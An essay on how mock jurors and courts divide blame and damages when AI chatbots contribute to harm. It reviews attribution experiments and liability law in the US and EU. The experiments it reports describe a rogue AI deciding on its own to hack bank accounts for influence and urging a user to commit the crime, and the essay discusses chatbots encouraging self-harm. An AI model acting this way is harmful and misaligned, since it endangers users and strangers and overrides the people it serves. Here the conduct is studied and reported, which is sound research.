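María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado recruited almost 700 people in Britain and the United States for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. In each of their five studies, participants read about an AI system and a user, Henry Brown, whose conversation led to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could foresee them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

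In the first study, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack the accounts. The 50 participants rated the AI 80.4 for causality and Brown 42.2. When Brown instead told the AI to break into the bank, other participants rated him 82 and the AI 62. So people put more blame on the party that had chosen to commit the crime, not simply on whoever acted last.

In another version, Brown only tells the AI about political projects he would like to fund, and the AI decides to get rich because money would bring it influence. Brown still got 49 for blame, almost the same as when he had asked for money, which suggests that some people fault a user just for having the conversation. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) also often criticized the person in the story for continuing to deal with a misbehaving AI, and many wondered why that person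 hadn't shut it down and used another.

A bereaved family could face the same reaction, although a teenager who depends on a chatbot is much less able to stop using it. People may blame the user less when they can see that the chatbot is manipulating them. In one scenario in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), about a chatbot whose reasoning was opaque, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some also felt that companies use disclaimers to deflect blame.

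### When the AI gives the instructions

Carro and Lagnado's third study most resembles a chatbot encouraging a user, because the AI speaks and the human acts. In one version, a rogue AI tells Brown to make money by breaking into the bank, and he does. In another, it tells him only to make money, and the break-in is his own idea. The table gives the average blame ratings for these and the other versions, including two that added the AI's developer.

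| What happens | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money; AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and hack | 49 | 73 | – |
| AI tells the user to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | – |
| AI tells the user to make money; user decides to hack | 94 | 26 | – |
| User tells the AI to hack; developer ignored a known danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |
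| User asks for money; AI decides to hack; developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants rated Brown's blame at 87 when he told the AI to hack the bank, but rated the AI's at only 57 when it told him to do it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to disobey. This is essentially the defense that the user made the decision, which these participants seem to have found fairly persuasive.

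Participants still gave the AI considerable blame for an instruction that an adult was free to ignore. The AI's blame rating fell to 26 when it had let him choose the method and hadn't suggested a crime. A jury might likewise blame a chatbot more if it discussed the details of a user's plan than if it was vaguely supportive.

But Brown is unlike most of the users in the lawsuits. He is robbing strangers, he isn't ill or deceived, and nobody has spent months wearing him down, so his ratings are a poor guide to how people would judge a suicidal 16-year-old. The AI is also unusual, since it wants the money for its own political campaign. Results may differ in a setting closer to therapy. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 study by Mengxuan Helen Qiao and colleagues in which people judged human and AI agents about equally in a mental health context.

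### Does blaming the developer let the user off?

The versions with only Brown and the AI don't measure what people think of the company. In the fourth study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer, who is in the position of a chatbot provider. In the version where Brown orders the hacking, the developer had found in tests that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

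Participants blamed the developer heavily in both cases, although it was not involved in the conversation. They also blamed it about as much for ignoring the test results as for testing too little, so a provider may not reduce its blame by not looking for problems.

These ratings also partly test whether people treat blame as a fixed amount. Each party had its own scale, so participants could blame one without taking points from another. If they had been dividing a fixed amount anyway, the developer's points would have had to come from Brown and the AI. When the AI chose the crime, adding a developer, who was rated 82, lowered the combined blame of Brown and the AI only from 123 to 105. When Brown ordered the crime, the developer was rated 78 and the combined blame of the other two didn't fall at all.

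Totals above 100 are weaker evidence by themselves, because a participant could use 100 to mean "the most to blame" rather than "all of the blame". The better test is whether one party's rating falls when another party appears.

Brown's ratings did fall somewhat when the AI chose the crime, from 50 to 36 for blame and from 51 to 38 for causality, while the AI's ratings did not change significantly. These results do not establish that a blameworthy company excuses the user but not the machine. The fall in Brown's ratings was only just statistically significant, and the difference between that fall and the AI's was not significant. Carro and Lagnado also compared participants from separate studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

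The fifth study is harder to reconcile with the view that people judge each party on its own conduct. Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. This description added no new wrongdoing. Yet when the AI chose the crime, Brown's blame rating was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was described as a single system. When he had ordered the crime, his rating stayed high. People may therefore spread blame around when the user's guilt is unclear, and a lawyer could influence them by listing a chatbot's filters, memory and model as separate things that failed.

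A simpler experiment shows that blame doesn't depend only on the number of culprits. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) asked 83 students about a team of four chefs on a television show. Two made starters, one made the main dish and one made dessert. To win, the team needed at least one good starter, a good main dish and a good dessert.

When all four dishes failed, the students rated one starter chef's blame at 5.55 out of 7. That rating fell to 4.46 when the other starter was good, and barely changed when one of the other courses was good. If the students had been dividing a fixed amount of blame, the rating should have risen whenever a teammate succeeded, because fewer people would have been left to blame. The students apparently cared about whether the team had still needed this chef's dish. Zultan and colleagues found the same pattern in two further experiments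 with team games.

### Mock jurors who can't blame the machine

A real verdict form would not let jurors assign blame to a chatbot. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues investigated what happens to the blame people would otherwise have given the chatbot. They trained 199 Americans to recognize legal fault, then gave each of them two of four invented cases.

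The participants divided 100% of the fault three times. The first time, they could assign it to the victim, the user, the company offering the AI and the AI itself. Before the second, the researchers told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear any fault. Before the third, the participants learned how the percentages would determine the compensation.

In the first round, 36% of participants who passed the attention checks gave the AI some fault in at least one case. How they treated the AI's share in the next round depends on how one counts. For one case, three participants first gave the victim 10% of the fault, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, and each then reacted differently.

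| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Kept the others' shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame away from the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

If the company should take on the AI's whole share of the blame, as an employer answers for an employee, then only the first of these people assigned that share correctly. By that standard, fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 73% of the allocations that had blamed the AI. But a person who keeps everyone else's shares in proportion has to raise all of them, because the percentages must still total 100. If we count only shifts larger than this, the figure falls to 27%.

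The 27% is better evidence than the 73% that people actively turn their blame on the victim or user. The 73% still matters for compensation, because a larger share of blame for the victim usually means less money, whatever the reason. With a $100,000 loss, the participant who raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% would have reduced the victim's compensation by $15,000.

Because the shares had to add up to a fixed total, this experiment also can't show whether people think of blame as a fixed amount. When the AI was left out, somebody else's share had to rise, even if the participant thought no worse of them. On separate scales like Carro and Lagnado's, the participant could have left every other rating unchanged.

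### The man who ignored the warning

Of the four cases, the closest to dangerous advice involves an obese man who asks a fit friend for help losing weight. The friend gets a diet from an AI system, along with a warning that anyone with a kidney condition should see a doctor first. He passes on both and adds his own suggestion of a weekly 24-hour fast. The man has a kidney condition he has never mentioned to his friend. He fasts without seeing a doctor and ends up in the hospital with a $100,000 bill.

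Very few participants blamed the AI when they could, which is reasonable, since the man's doctor testified that the AI's diet was safe. Once they could no longer blame the AI, they gave the man an average of 64% of the fault, although Nguyen and colleagues had written the case to suggest about 50%.

The harmful advice in this experiment came from a human friend, so the experiment doesn't test what people think of a chatbot that gives such advice. This limits its value to a provider, who might cite the result as evidence that jurors expect adults to heed warnings. The man also knew something important that his friend didn't, whereas the trekker had told her chatbot about her symptoms. A closer test would have the AI recommend the fast after the man tells it about his kidneys.

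### Do jurors adjust the facts to get the money right?

The final round tested whether people change their view of the facts when they learn the financial consequences. In some states, a victim who bears any fault recovers nothing, while in others this happens only if they bear at least half. Other rules can make a company pay everything the victim is entitled to if the company bears any fault or more than half, depending on the rule. A sympathetic juror might therefore shift a percentage point or two of blame to get the victim paid.

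Participants who had learned one of these rules crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 allocations, nine times in the victim's favor. Among people who learned about rules without thresholds, 3 of 131 allocations crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a significant effect alone, but together they raised the share of allocations on the victim's side by an estimated 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6.

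Among participants who crossed the threshold, nobody who gave a reason mentioned the money. One cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to recover compensation, and repeated almost the same reasons as before. Another raised a company's share of the blame from 10% to 51%, assuming that it had reassured the user about his data, which was not in the story.

This doesn't prove that real jurors ignore thresholds, since many participants had started far from one. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who compared real verdicts across states. Juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50% in states where this would have left the victim with nothing. That might be because of other differences between the states, or because jurors were reluctant to deny an injured person compensation.

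### How would people judge a human reviewer?

None of these cases includes an employee who reads a dangerous conversation and closes the file. Research on teams suggests that people would ask whether such an employee made the difference and how much depended on them beforehand. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) call these *pivotality* and *criticality* in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*.

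They measure pivotality with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. They give someone a criticality of 1 if that person's success is necessary, and if any one of several people could do the job, those people share the 1 equally.

Forty people rated the responsibility of players in various team games. When all four members of a team had failed, participants held a player more responsible if the team had needed everyone to succeed than if one success would have been enough. Pivotality, meaning how close a player was to being able to change the team's result, predicts the opposite on its own, because a player could have rescued the team alone only if one success was enough. But pivotality also affected the ratings. Among players whose success had been equally critical to the team, the average rating was 82 out of 100 if the player could have won the game alone, and 48 if two teammates'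 results would also have had to change. A formula combining criticality and pivotality matched the ratings better than either did separately.

Suppose the trekker's provider could have organized its reviews in three ways. Suppose also that escalating her case would have saved her, but everyone involved chose to do nothing.

| Who can escalate a case | Criticality of each person | Pivotality of each person |
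|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, alone | 1 | 1 |
| Any one of three reviewers | 1/3 | 1 |
| A reviewer and a manager, only if both agree | 1 | 1/2 |

If people judge reviewers as they judge players, they will blame the lone reviewer more than each of the three reviewers, even though all four read the same messages and made the same mistake.

The games leave out people's jobs, which matter a great deal here. Nguyen and colleagues' participants judged whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one that met more of these conditions received at least as much of the fault in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. A reviewer meets both conditions and the silent guest at the trekker's lodge meets only one, so we should expect people to blame the reviewer more.

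In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) put 274 people in a position a little like a reviewer's. The participants watched over a simulated autonomous drone and chose how to deal with ten critical situations. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. When the drone crashed, participants with only one option felt less responsible than the others did, but they didn't hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

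This is further evidence against a fixed total of responsibility, because the responsibility that the overseers stopped feeling did not go to anyone else. It also suggests a risk for providers, since a reviewer whose instructions allow only one response may feel like a bystander while managers assume that a responsible human is in charge. But Faas and colleagues asked people about their own responsibility, and a grieving family or a jury might judge the same reviewer more harshly.

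### From a survey to a jury room

A real trial differs from these experiments in ways that could change the result. Participants learn from the stories what happened and who did it. In a suit like the Raines', the parties disagree about whether the chatbot made any difference, and jurors would have to work that out from months of messages. Jurors would also be considering the death of a child, which is very different from losing money to a hacker.

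The participants were mostly online volunteers or students, and they answered alone. Jurors have to discuss the case, so they may correct someone who has misunderstood the law, but a confident juror may also talk the others out of a sound view. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 who opened the survey didn't finish it, so real jurors may be less educated or patient than the people who did.

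Their review of earlier research includes findings that favor each side. In interviews and experiments by Valerie Hans, jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also suspicious of injured people who sued. Gabriel Lima and colleagues found that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expect developers to pay more.

Researchers could easily test the trekker's case directly. They could tell only half of their participants that a reviewer had read her messages and closed the file. All participants would rate the fault of the chatbot's designers on a separate scale before dividing the fault into percentages, first alone and then in groups of twelve. If learning of the reviewer's mistake lowered the designers' percentage but not their rating, jurors would only appear to treat blame as a fixed total because the verdict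 form uses percentages. If it lowered both, the jurors would already think of blame that way.

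## Who pays, and how much?

After a jury divides the fault, the court converts the percentages into money. US states do this so differently that the same verdict can be worth $700,000 in one state and nothing in another. In the variant of the trekker's story where a chatbot and a trek operator both encouraged her to climb, a jury might value her family's loss at $1,000,000 and put 30% of the fault on her, 60% on the chatbot's provider and 10% on the operator.

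### The trekker's $1,000,000

Under *contributory negligence*, an injured person who was even slightly careless recovers nothing, so the trekker's family would get no money even though the provider was twice as much at fault as she was. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. still generally follow this rule in negligence cases. Every other state uses some form of *comparative fault*, so the court would subtract her share and leave her family $700,000.

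Pure comparative fault reduces an injured person's damages by their share of the fault, so even someone 90% at fault can recover the other 10%. Most states use a modified form, which bars recovery at 50% fault in some states and only above 50% in others. If the jury had assigned 55% of the fault to the trekker, 35% to the provider and 10% to the operator, her family would recover $450,000 under the pure form and nothing under either modified form. In states that bar recovery only above 50%, raising her share from 50% to 51% would cost her family $500,000, though mock jurors who learned of such thresholds rarely changed their percentages enough to cross one.

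A second set of rules determines whom the family can collect from, which matters when one party can't pay. Suppose the operator is insolvent. Under *several liability*, each party owes only its own share, so the family collects $600,000 from the provider and loses the operator's $100,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the family can collect the whole $700,000 from the provider, which may then try to recover $100,000 from the operator but bears the risk that the operator can't pay.

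Joint and several liability can be harsh. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes a defendant with 1% of the fault who must pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss because the main culprit is poor. Some states therefore impose this liability only on a party with more than half of the fault. Under that rule, the provider would owe the full $700,000 if it had 60% of the fault, but only its own share of $350,000 if it had 35%. Other states divide an insolvent party's share among everyone else, including the victim. Dividing the operator's 10% between the trekker and the provider in proportion to their fault would give her family about $667,000.

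The case for joint and several liability seems strongest when each party's conduct was enough to cause the whole harm, as it may have been here. If the chatbot would have sent her up the mountain whatever the operator did, the provider has little basis to object to paying on the ground that the operator caused her death.

### The reviewer's share

The human reviewer who closed the trekker's file has no separate share in these percentages, because the reviewer's fault is part of the provider's 60%. If the jury put 45% on the chatbot's design and 15% on the reviewer, the provider would owe both shares. An employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work even in states that have abolished joint and several liability, because the law treats employer and employee as one party for this purpose. The usual justification is that the company profits from the work, decides how its employees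 do it, and can insure against their mistakes.

The result may be different if the reviewer works for an outside contractor, because the contractor's 15% could be a separate share. Under several liability, the family would then lose $150,000 if the contractor had no money. A provider could reduce its bill by outsourcing its most difficult decisions to a poorly funded firm, unless a court found that the provider was careless in choosing or instructing that firm.

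In California, an employer who admits responsibility for an employee's carelessness can't also be assigned a separate share of fault for hiring that employee badly. The state's supreme court held this in *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011), a case about a truck driver. A provider might use this rule to keep the jury from hearing evidence that it trained its reviewers poorly. The rule wouldn't help against a claim that the chatbot itself was badly designed.

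### California's mixed rule

California adopted pure comparative fault in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and its supreme court extended the rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). The driver in *Daly* had died after being thrown from a car whose door latch was allegedly defective, and there was evidence that he had been drinking and was not wearing his seat belt. The court thought that juries could, in practice, compare a person's carelessness with a product's defect, though critics objected that they couldn't. So even if ChatGPT is a defective product, OpenAI could use its misuse argument, which is weak as a complete defense, to reduce the damages by the user's share of fault.

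Under Proposition 51, which California's voters passed in 1986, liability remains joint and several for *economic* loss, such as medical bills and lost income, but is only several for *non-economic* loss, such as pain or the loss of someone's companionship. Suppose $400,000 of the trekker's $1,000,000 is for lost income and $600,000 is for the loss of her companionship. With the operator insolvent, the provider owes 70% of the lost income ($280,000) and 60% of the rest ($360,000), or $640,000 in all.

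| What her family collects | Her share is 30% | Her share is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Modified comparative fault, everyone can pay | $700,000 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault, everyone can pay | $700,000 | $450,000 |
| Pure, operator insolvent, joint and several liability | $700,000 | $450,000 |
| Pure, operator insolvent, several liability | $600,000 | $350,000 |
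| California, operator insolvent | $640,000 | $390,000 |

Proposition 51 matters most when a child dies, because children usually earn nothing, so nearly all of the loss is non-economic. It also matters when someone other than the defendant killed the victim. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar for poor security and 5% on the customer. An appeals court held that the bar owed only its 20% of the non-economic damages, even though the attack was intentional.

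Suppose a California jury put 80% of the fault for a child's death at Tumbler Ridge on the attacker and 20% on OpenAI, and valued the loss at $100,000 economic and $2,000,000 non-economic. OpenAI would owe $500,000, which is all of the economic loss and 20% of the non-economic loss. The parents would probably never collect the attacker's share, the other $1,600,000. Their lawyers therefore have the difficult task of persuading the jury both that OpenAI was at fault and that its share was large compared with the attacker's. The court might instead apply the law of British Columbia.

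Defective products are an exception. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that companies in the same chain of distribution are jointly liable for all the harm a defective product causes, including non-economic harm. If a chatbot counts as a defective product, and one company supplies the model while another offers it under its own brand, a family could collect everything recoverable from whichever company has money. This is another reason the parties care so much about whether a chatbot is a product.

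### Can a suicidal user be at fault?

The trekker's mistake is fairly easy to identify. She felt ill and knew she was climbing, and a careful person might have asked somebody at the lodge. Assigning a percentage of fault to someone who was suicidal is much harder.

California measures a child's conduct against that of a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, so a jury shouldn't judge a 16-year-old as it would an adult. Some courts don't reduce damages at all if the defendant's job was to prevent self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a patient hospitalized after an overdose jumped from a window. New Jersey's supreme court refused to count the patient's act as fault because the hospital had a duty to prevent it. The British judges in *Reeves*, however, halved the damages after a prisoner's suicide.

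The New Jersey approach seems better when the provider had recognized that the user was in danger. If a reviewer has read the messages and knows that the user can't be relied on to stay safe, it makes little sense for the provider to blame the user for failing to do so. A provider that had no warning has a stronger claim to reduced damages, but it is also less likely to have been careless.

### The EU's new directive

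In the European Union, the main change is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products. An update that substantially modifies a product counts as supplying it anew, so a major new version of a chatbot could fall under the new rules even if the service began earlier.

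The directive settles much of what American courts are still arguing about. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs on a user's phone or in a data center, and whether or not the user pays for it. The maker is strictly liable for defects. But "information" and services as such are not products, so a provider may still argue that its chatbot is one of these. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes asking whether the company gives people software to use as a tool or uses the software to deliver a service. It finds that, on this test, a companion chatbot would "clearly qualify as a product". Even if a court disagreed, a defective content filter running in the background might count as a separate product. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on these questions.

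The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induced a user to self-harm. A person could claim for a delusion that a chatbot caused, even without physical injury, but not for merely being upset by it. Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that it is still unclear which conditions qualify and how much medical evidence national courts will require.

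A claimant normally still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Three provisions make this easier:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which might include chat logs and test results. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Once a claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if damage of that kind typically results from such a defect.
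- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The provider can rebut each presumption. The second may help bereaved families less than it seems to, because nobody has established that suicide typically results from a sycophantic chatbot. The third looks more useful, because families can benefit from it without explaining how the model works. But the difficulty in these cases is often proving why the user acted. The European Law Institute expects causation to be a particular obstacle where software only prompted a person to make a harmful decision.

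The directive's rules on shared fault differ from California's. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the third party's act doesn't reduce what the maker owes. The trekker's provider couldn't subtract the operator's 10%, whether or not the operator could pay it. If a chatbot's defect helped cause a shooting, the provider couldn't subtract the gunman's share either, although the families would still have to prove that the defect was a cause. However, a court may reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault. The directive doesn't set the size of the reduction, so the trekker's 30% might cost her family more in one country than in another.

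If several companies are liable under the directive, the claimant can recover full damages from any one of them. These companies can include the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside another company's chatbot. If a maker is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative is also liable, so a family has someone in the EU to sue. A contract with the user cannot limit this liability. A provider can escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That has been hard to argue about sycophancy since at least 2025.

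The directive probably doesn't cover a human reviewer who reads a conversation and takes no action, because a person's judgment is neither software nor a digital service. A family would have to rely on national negligence law instead. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the center-right said the EU's AI Act was enough.

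### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

When one company develops an AI system and another uses it, they may also disagree about how much each should pay. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires courts to divide liability between the developer and the *deployer*, the business that uses the system, according to each one's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law creates no new joint and several liability.

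The law applies only to discrimination claims over important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It also exempts most general-purpose chatbots if their terms of use forbid using them for such decisions and nobody markets them for that purpose. So it would not help the trekker's family. But it is one of the first American statutes on how an AI developer and its business customer should share fault, and other legislatures may copy it.

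*Relative fault* alone would be a poor way to divide damages for injuries, because a small company that puts its brand on somebody else's model may have no money, and the family would then lose that company's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* instead suggests an exception that would make anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. This would protect victims when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because the court subtracts the victim's share before anyone pays.

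Companies can also agree in advance who will pay by using an *indemnity clause*, in which one promises to cover the other's liability. Suppose the company offering a chatbot has promised to cover the company that built the model. The clause doesn't change what either company owes the family, so the family can still sue the model's builder, which can then claim the money from the chatbot company. If the chatbot company is bankrupt, the builder bears the loss.

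Such clauses can weaken a company's reason to be careful, since someone else will pay for its mistakes. Colorado's law voids them where they would cover a company's own part in unlawful discrimination, though it allows insurance. The EU directive generally doesn't restrict them, and it specifically lets a small software firm and a manufacturer that uses its component agree that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from the firm. In both places, these clauses leave the injured person's rights unchanged.

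### Does the threat of paying make people careful?

Damages also give companies a reason to prevent further deaths. *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on healthcare, gives the usual rationale for product liability, that those who profit from a product should also pay for the harm its defects cause. Economists have known since the 1970s that splitting the costs among several parties need not weaken each party's reason to be careful.

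Suppose a provider and a trek operator together cause $1,000,000 of expected harm a year when both are careless. Each can spend $300,000 on precautions that prevent $400,000 of harm, whatever the other does. Both should take these precautions, because together they would spend $600,000 to prevent $800,000 of harm.

If each party had to pay for half of all the harm, neither would spend enough to prevent it. A provider that spent $300,000 on precautions might prevent $400,000 of harm, but it would cut its own bill by only $200,000.

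Under negligence law, only parties that fail to take reasonable care pay for the harm that occurs. If the operator is careful, a careless provider faces the remaining $600,000 alone. If both are careless, they might each pay $500,000. Either way, spending $300,000 on care is cheaper for the provider, and the same is true for the operator. Both therefore have a full incentive to take care, even though a court would never collect the same loss twice. If both companies are careful, neither pays for the remaining $200,000 of harm, so trekkers also have a reason to look after themselves.

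Reducing damages for the fault of a user in crisis gives that user little or no reason to take more care, and it can make the provider less careful. The prospect of a court awarding their parents $700,000 instead of $1,000,000 won't deter someone who is thinking about dying, and a user who wants to live already has a much stronger reason to be careful. Suppose the provider is strictly liable for all the harm, but courts take off 30% for the users' fault. A $300,000 precaution that would have saved the provider $400,000 in damages now saves only $280,000, so the provider has no financial reason to take it. A reduction might still be fair to the provider, but that would have to be the reason for it.

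The threat is also weaker if most families never sue. Some never find the conversations, and others can't prove causation. If only one in five recovers anything, the careless provider's $600,000 bill falls to $120,000, and being careless is cheaper than being careful. Punitive damages and fines can make up the difference, which is a good argument for the penalties states such as Florida are seeking.

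Liability can also make a provider too cautious. A provider may have to pay damages when its chatbot contributes to a suicide, but it receives nothing for preventing one. Its cheapest option might be to end every conversation that mentions suicide, even if more people die overall. Courts can reduce this risk by asking whether the provider's way of handling such conversations was reasonable for users in general, instead of treating every death after a conversation as proof that it wasn't.

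### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company that owes compensation may not have the money to pay it. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with Megan Garcia and other families. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company listed more than 200 parties to notify as creditors or in similar roles. The filing doesn't show that the lawsuits alone caused the bankruptcy, and the company also said that AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow".

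A bankruptcy filing generally stops lawsuits against the company. People with unpaid injury claims usually join the *unsecured creditors*, who share what is left after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. If $20 million were left for $100 million of unsecured claims, a family owed $700,000 would get $140,000. According to Bot Mutiny, Character Technologies told the court that it had filed "to engage in value-maximizing transactions", which could include selling the platform. Buyers in such sales usually take the business free of its old debts, so the characters may stay available to users while people the company harmed before the sale have a claim only on the proceeds.

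Joint and several liability matters most when one of the liable companies is bankrupt. If a court found Google liable for the same death, as Garcia had asked before she settled, a family could collect from Google whatever the bankrupt company couldn't pay. Under several liability, the family would lose the bankrupt company's share. The EU directive allows, but doesn't require, member states to set up funds, preferably without public money, to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent.

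The prospect of bankruptcy also gives companies less reason to take care beforehand. A start-up with $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, whether its chatbot causes $60 million of harm or $600 million. Large providers have much more to lose, so the problem is worst among small companies that build on other firms' models. Some of these companies' products may lack the safeguards of the large providers' own apps.

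Insurance can help with both problems. A liability policy covers damages and legal costs up to a limit, so an injured person can collect even if the company has little money. An insurer that may have to pay for deaths also has a reason to check how a chatbot handles a crisis and to charge careless providers more. But if insurers can't tell careful providers from careless ones, insurance shields the careless ones from the consequences of their mistakes. California bars insurers from covering a company's willful wrongdoing, so if a family proves the company acted willfully, the insurer may not pay.

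Insurers can also decline the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. A legislature could require chatbot providers to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. Firms that could not find affordable coverage would then be kept out of the market. That might be a reasonable result for a company offering emotional companionship to teenagers.
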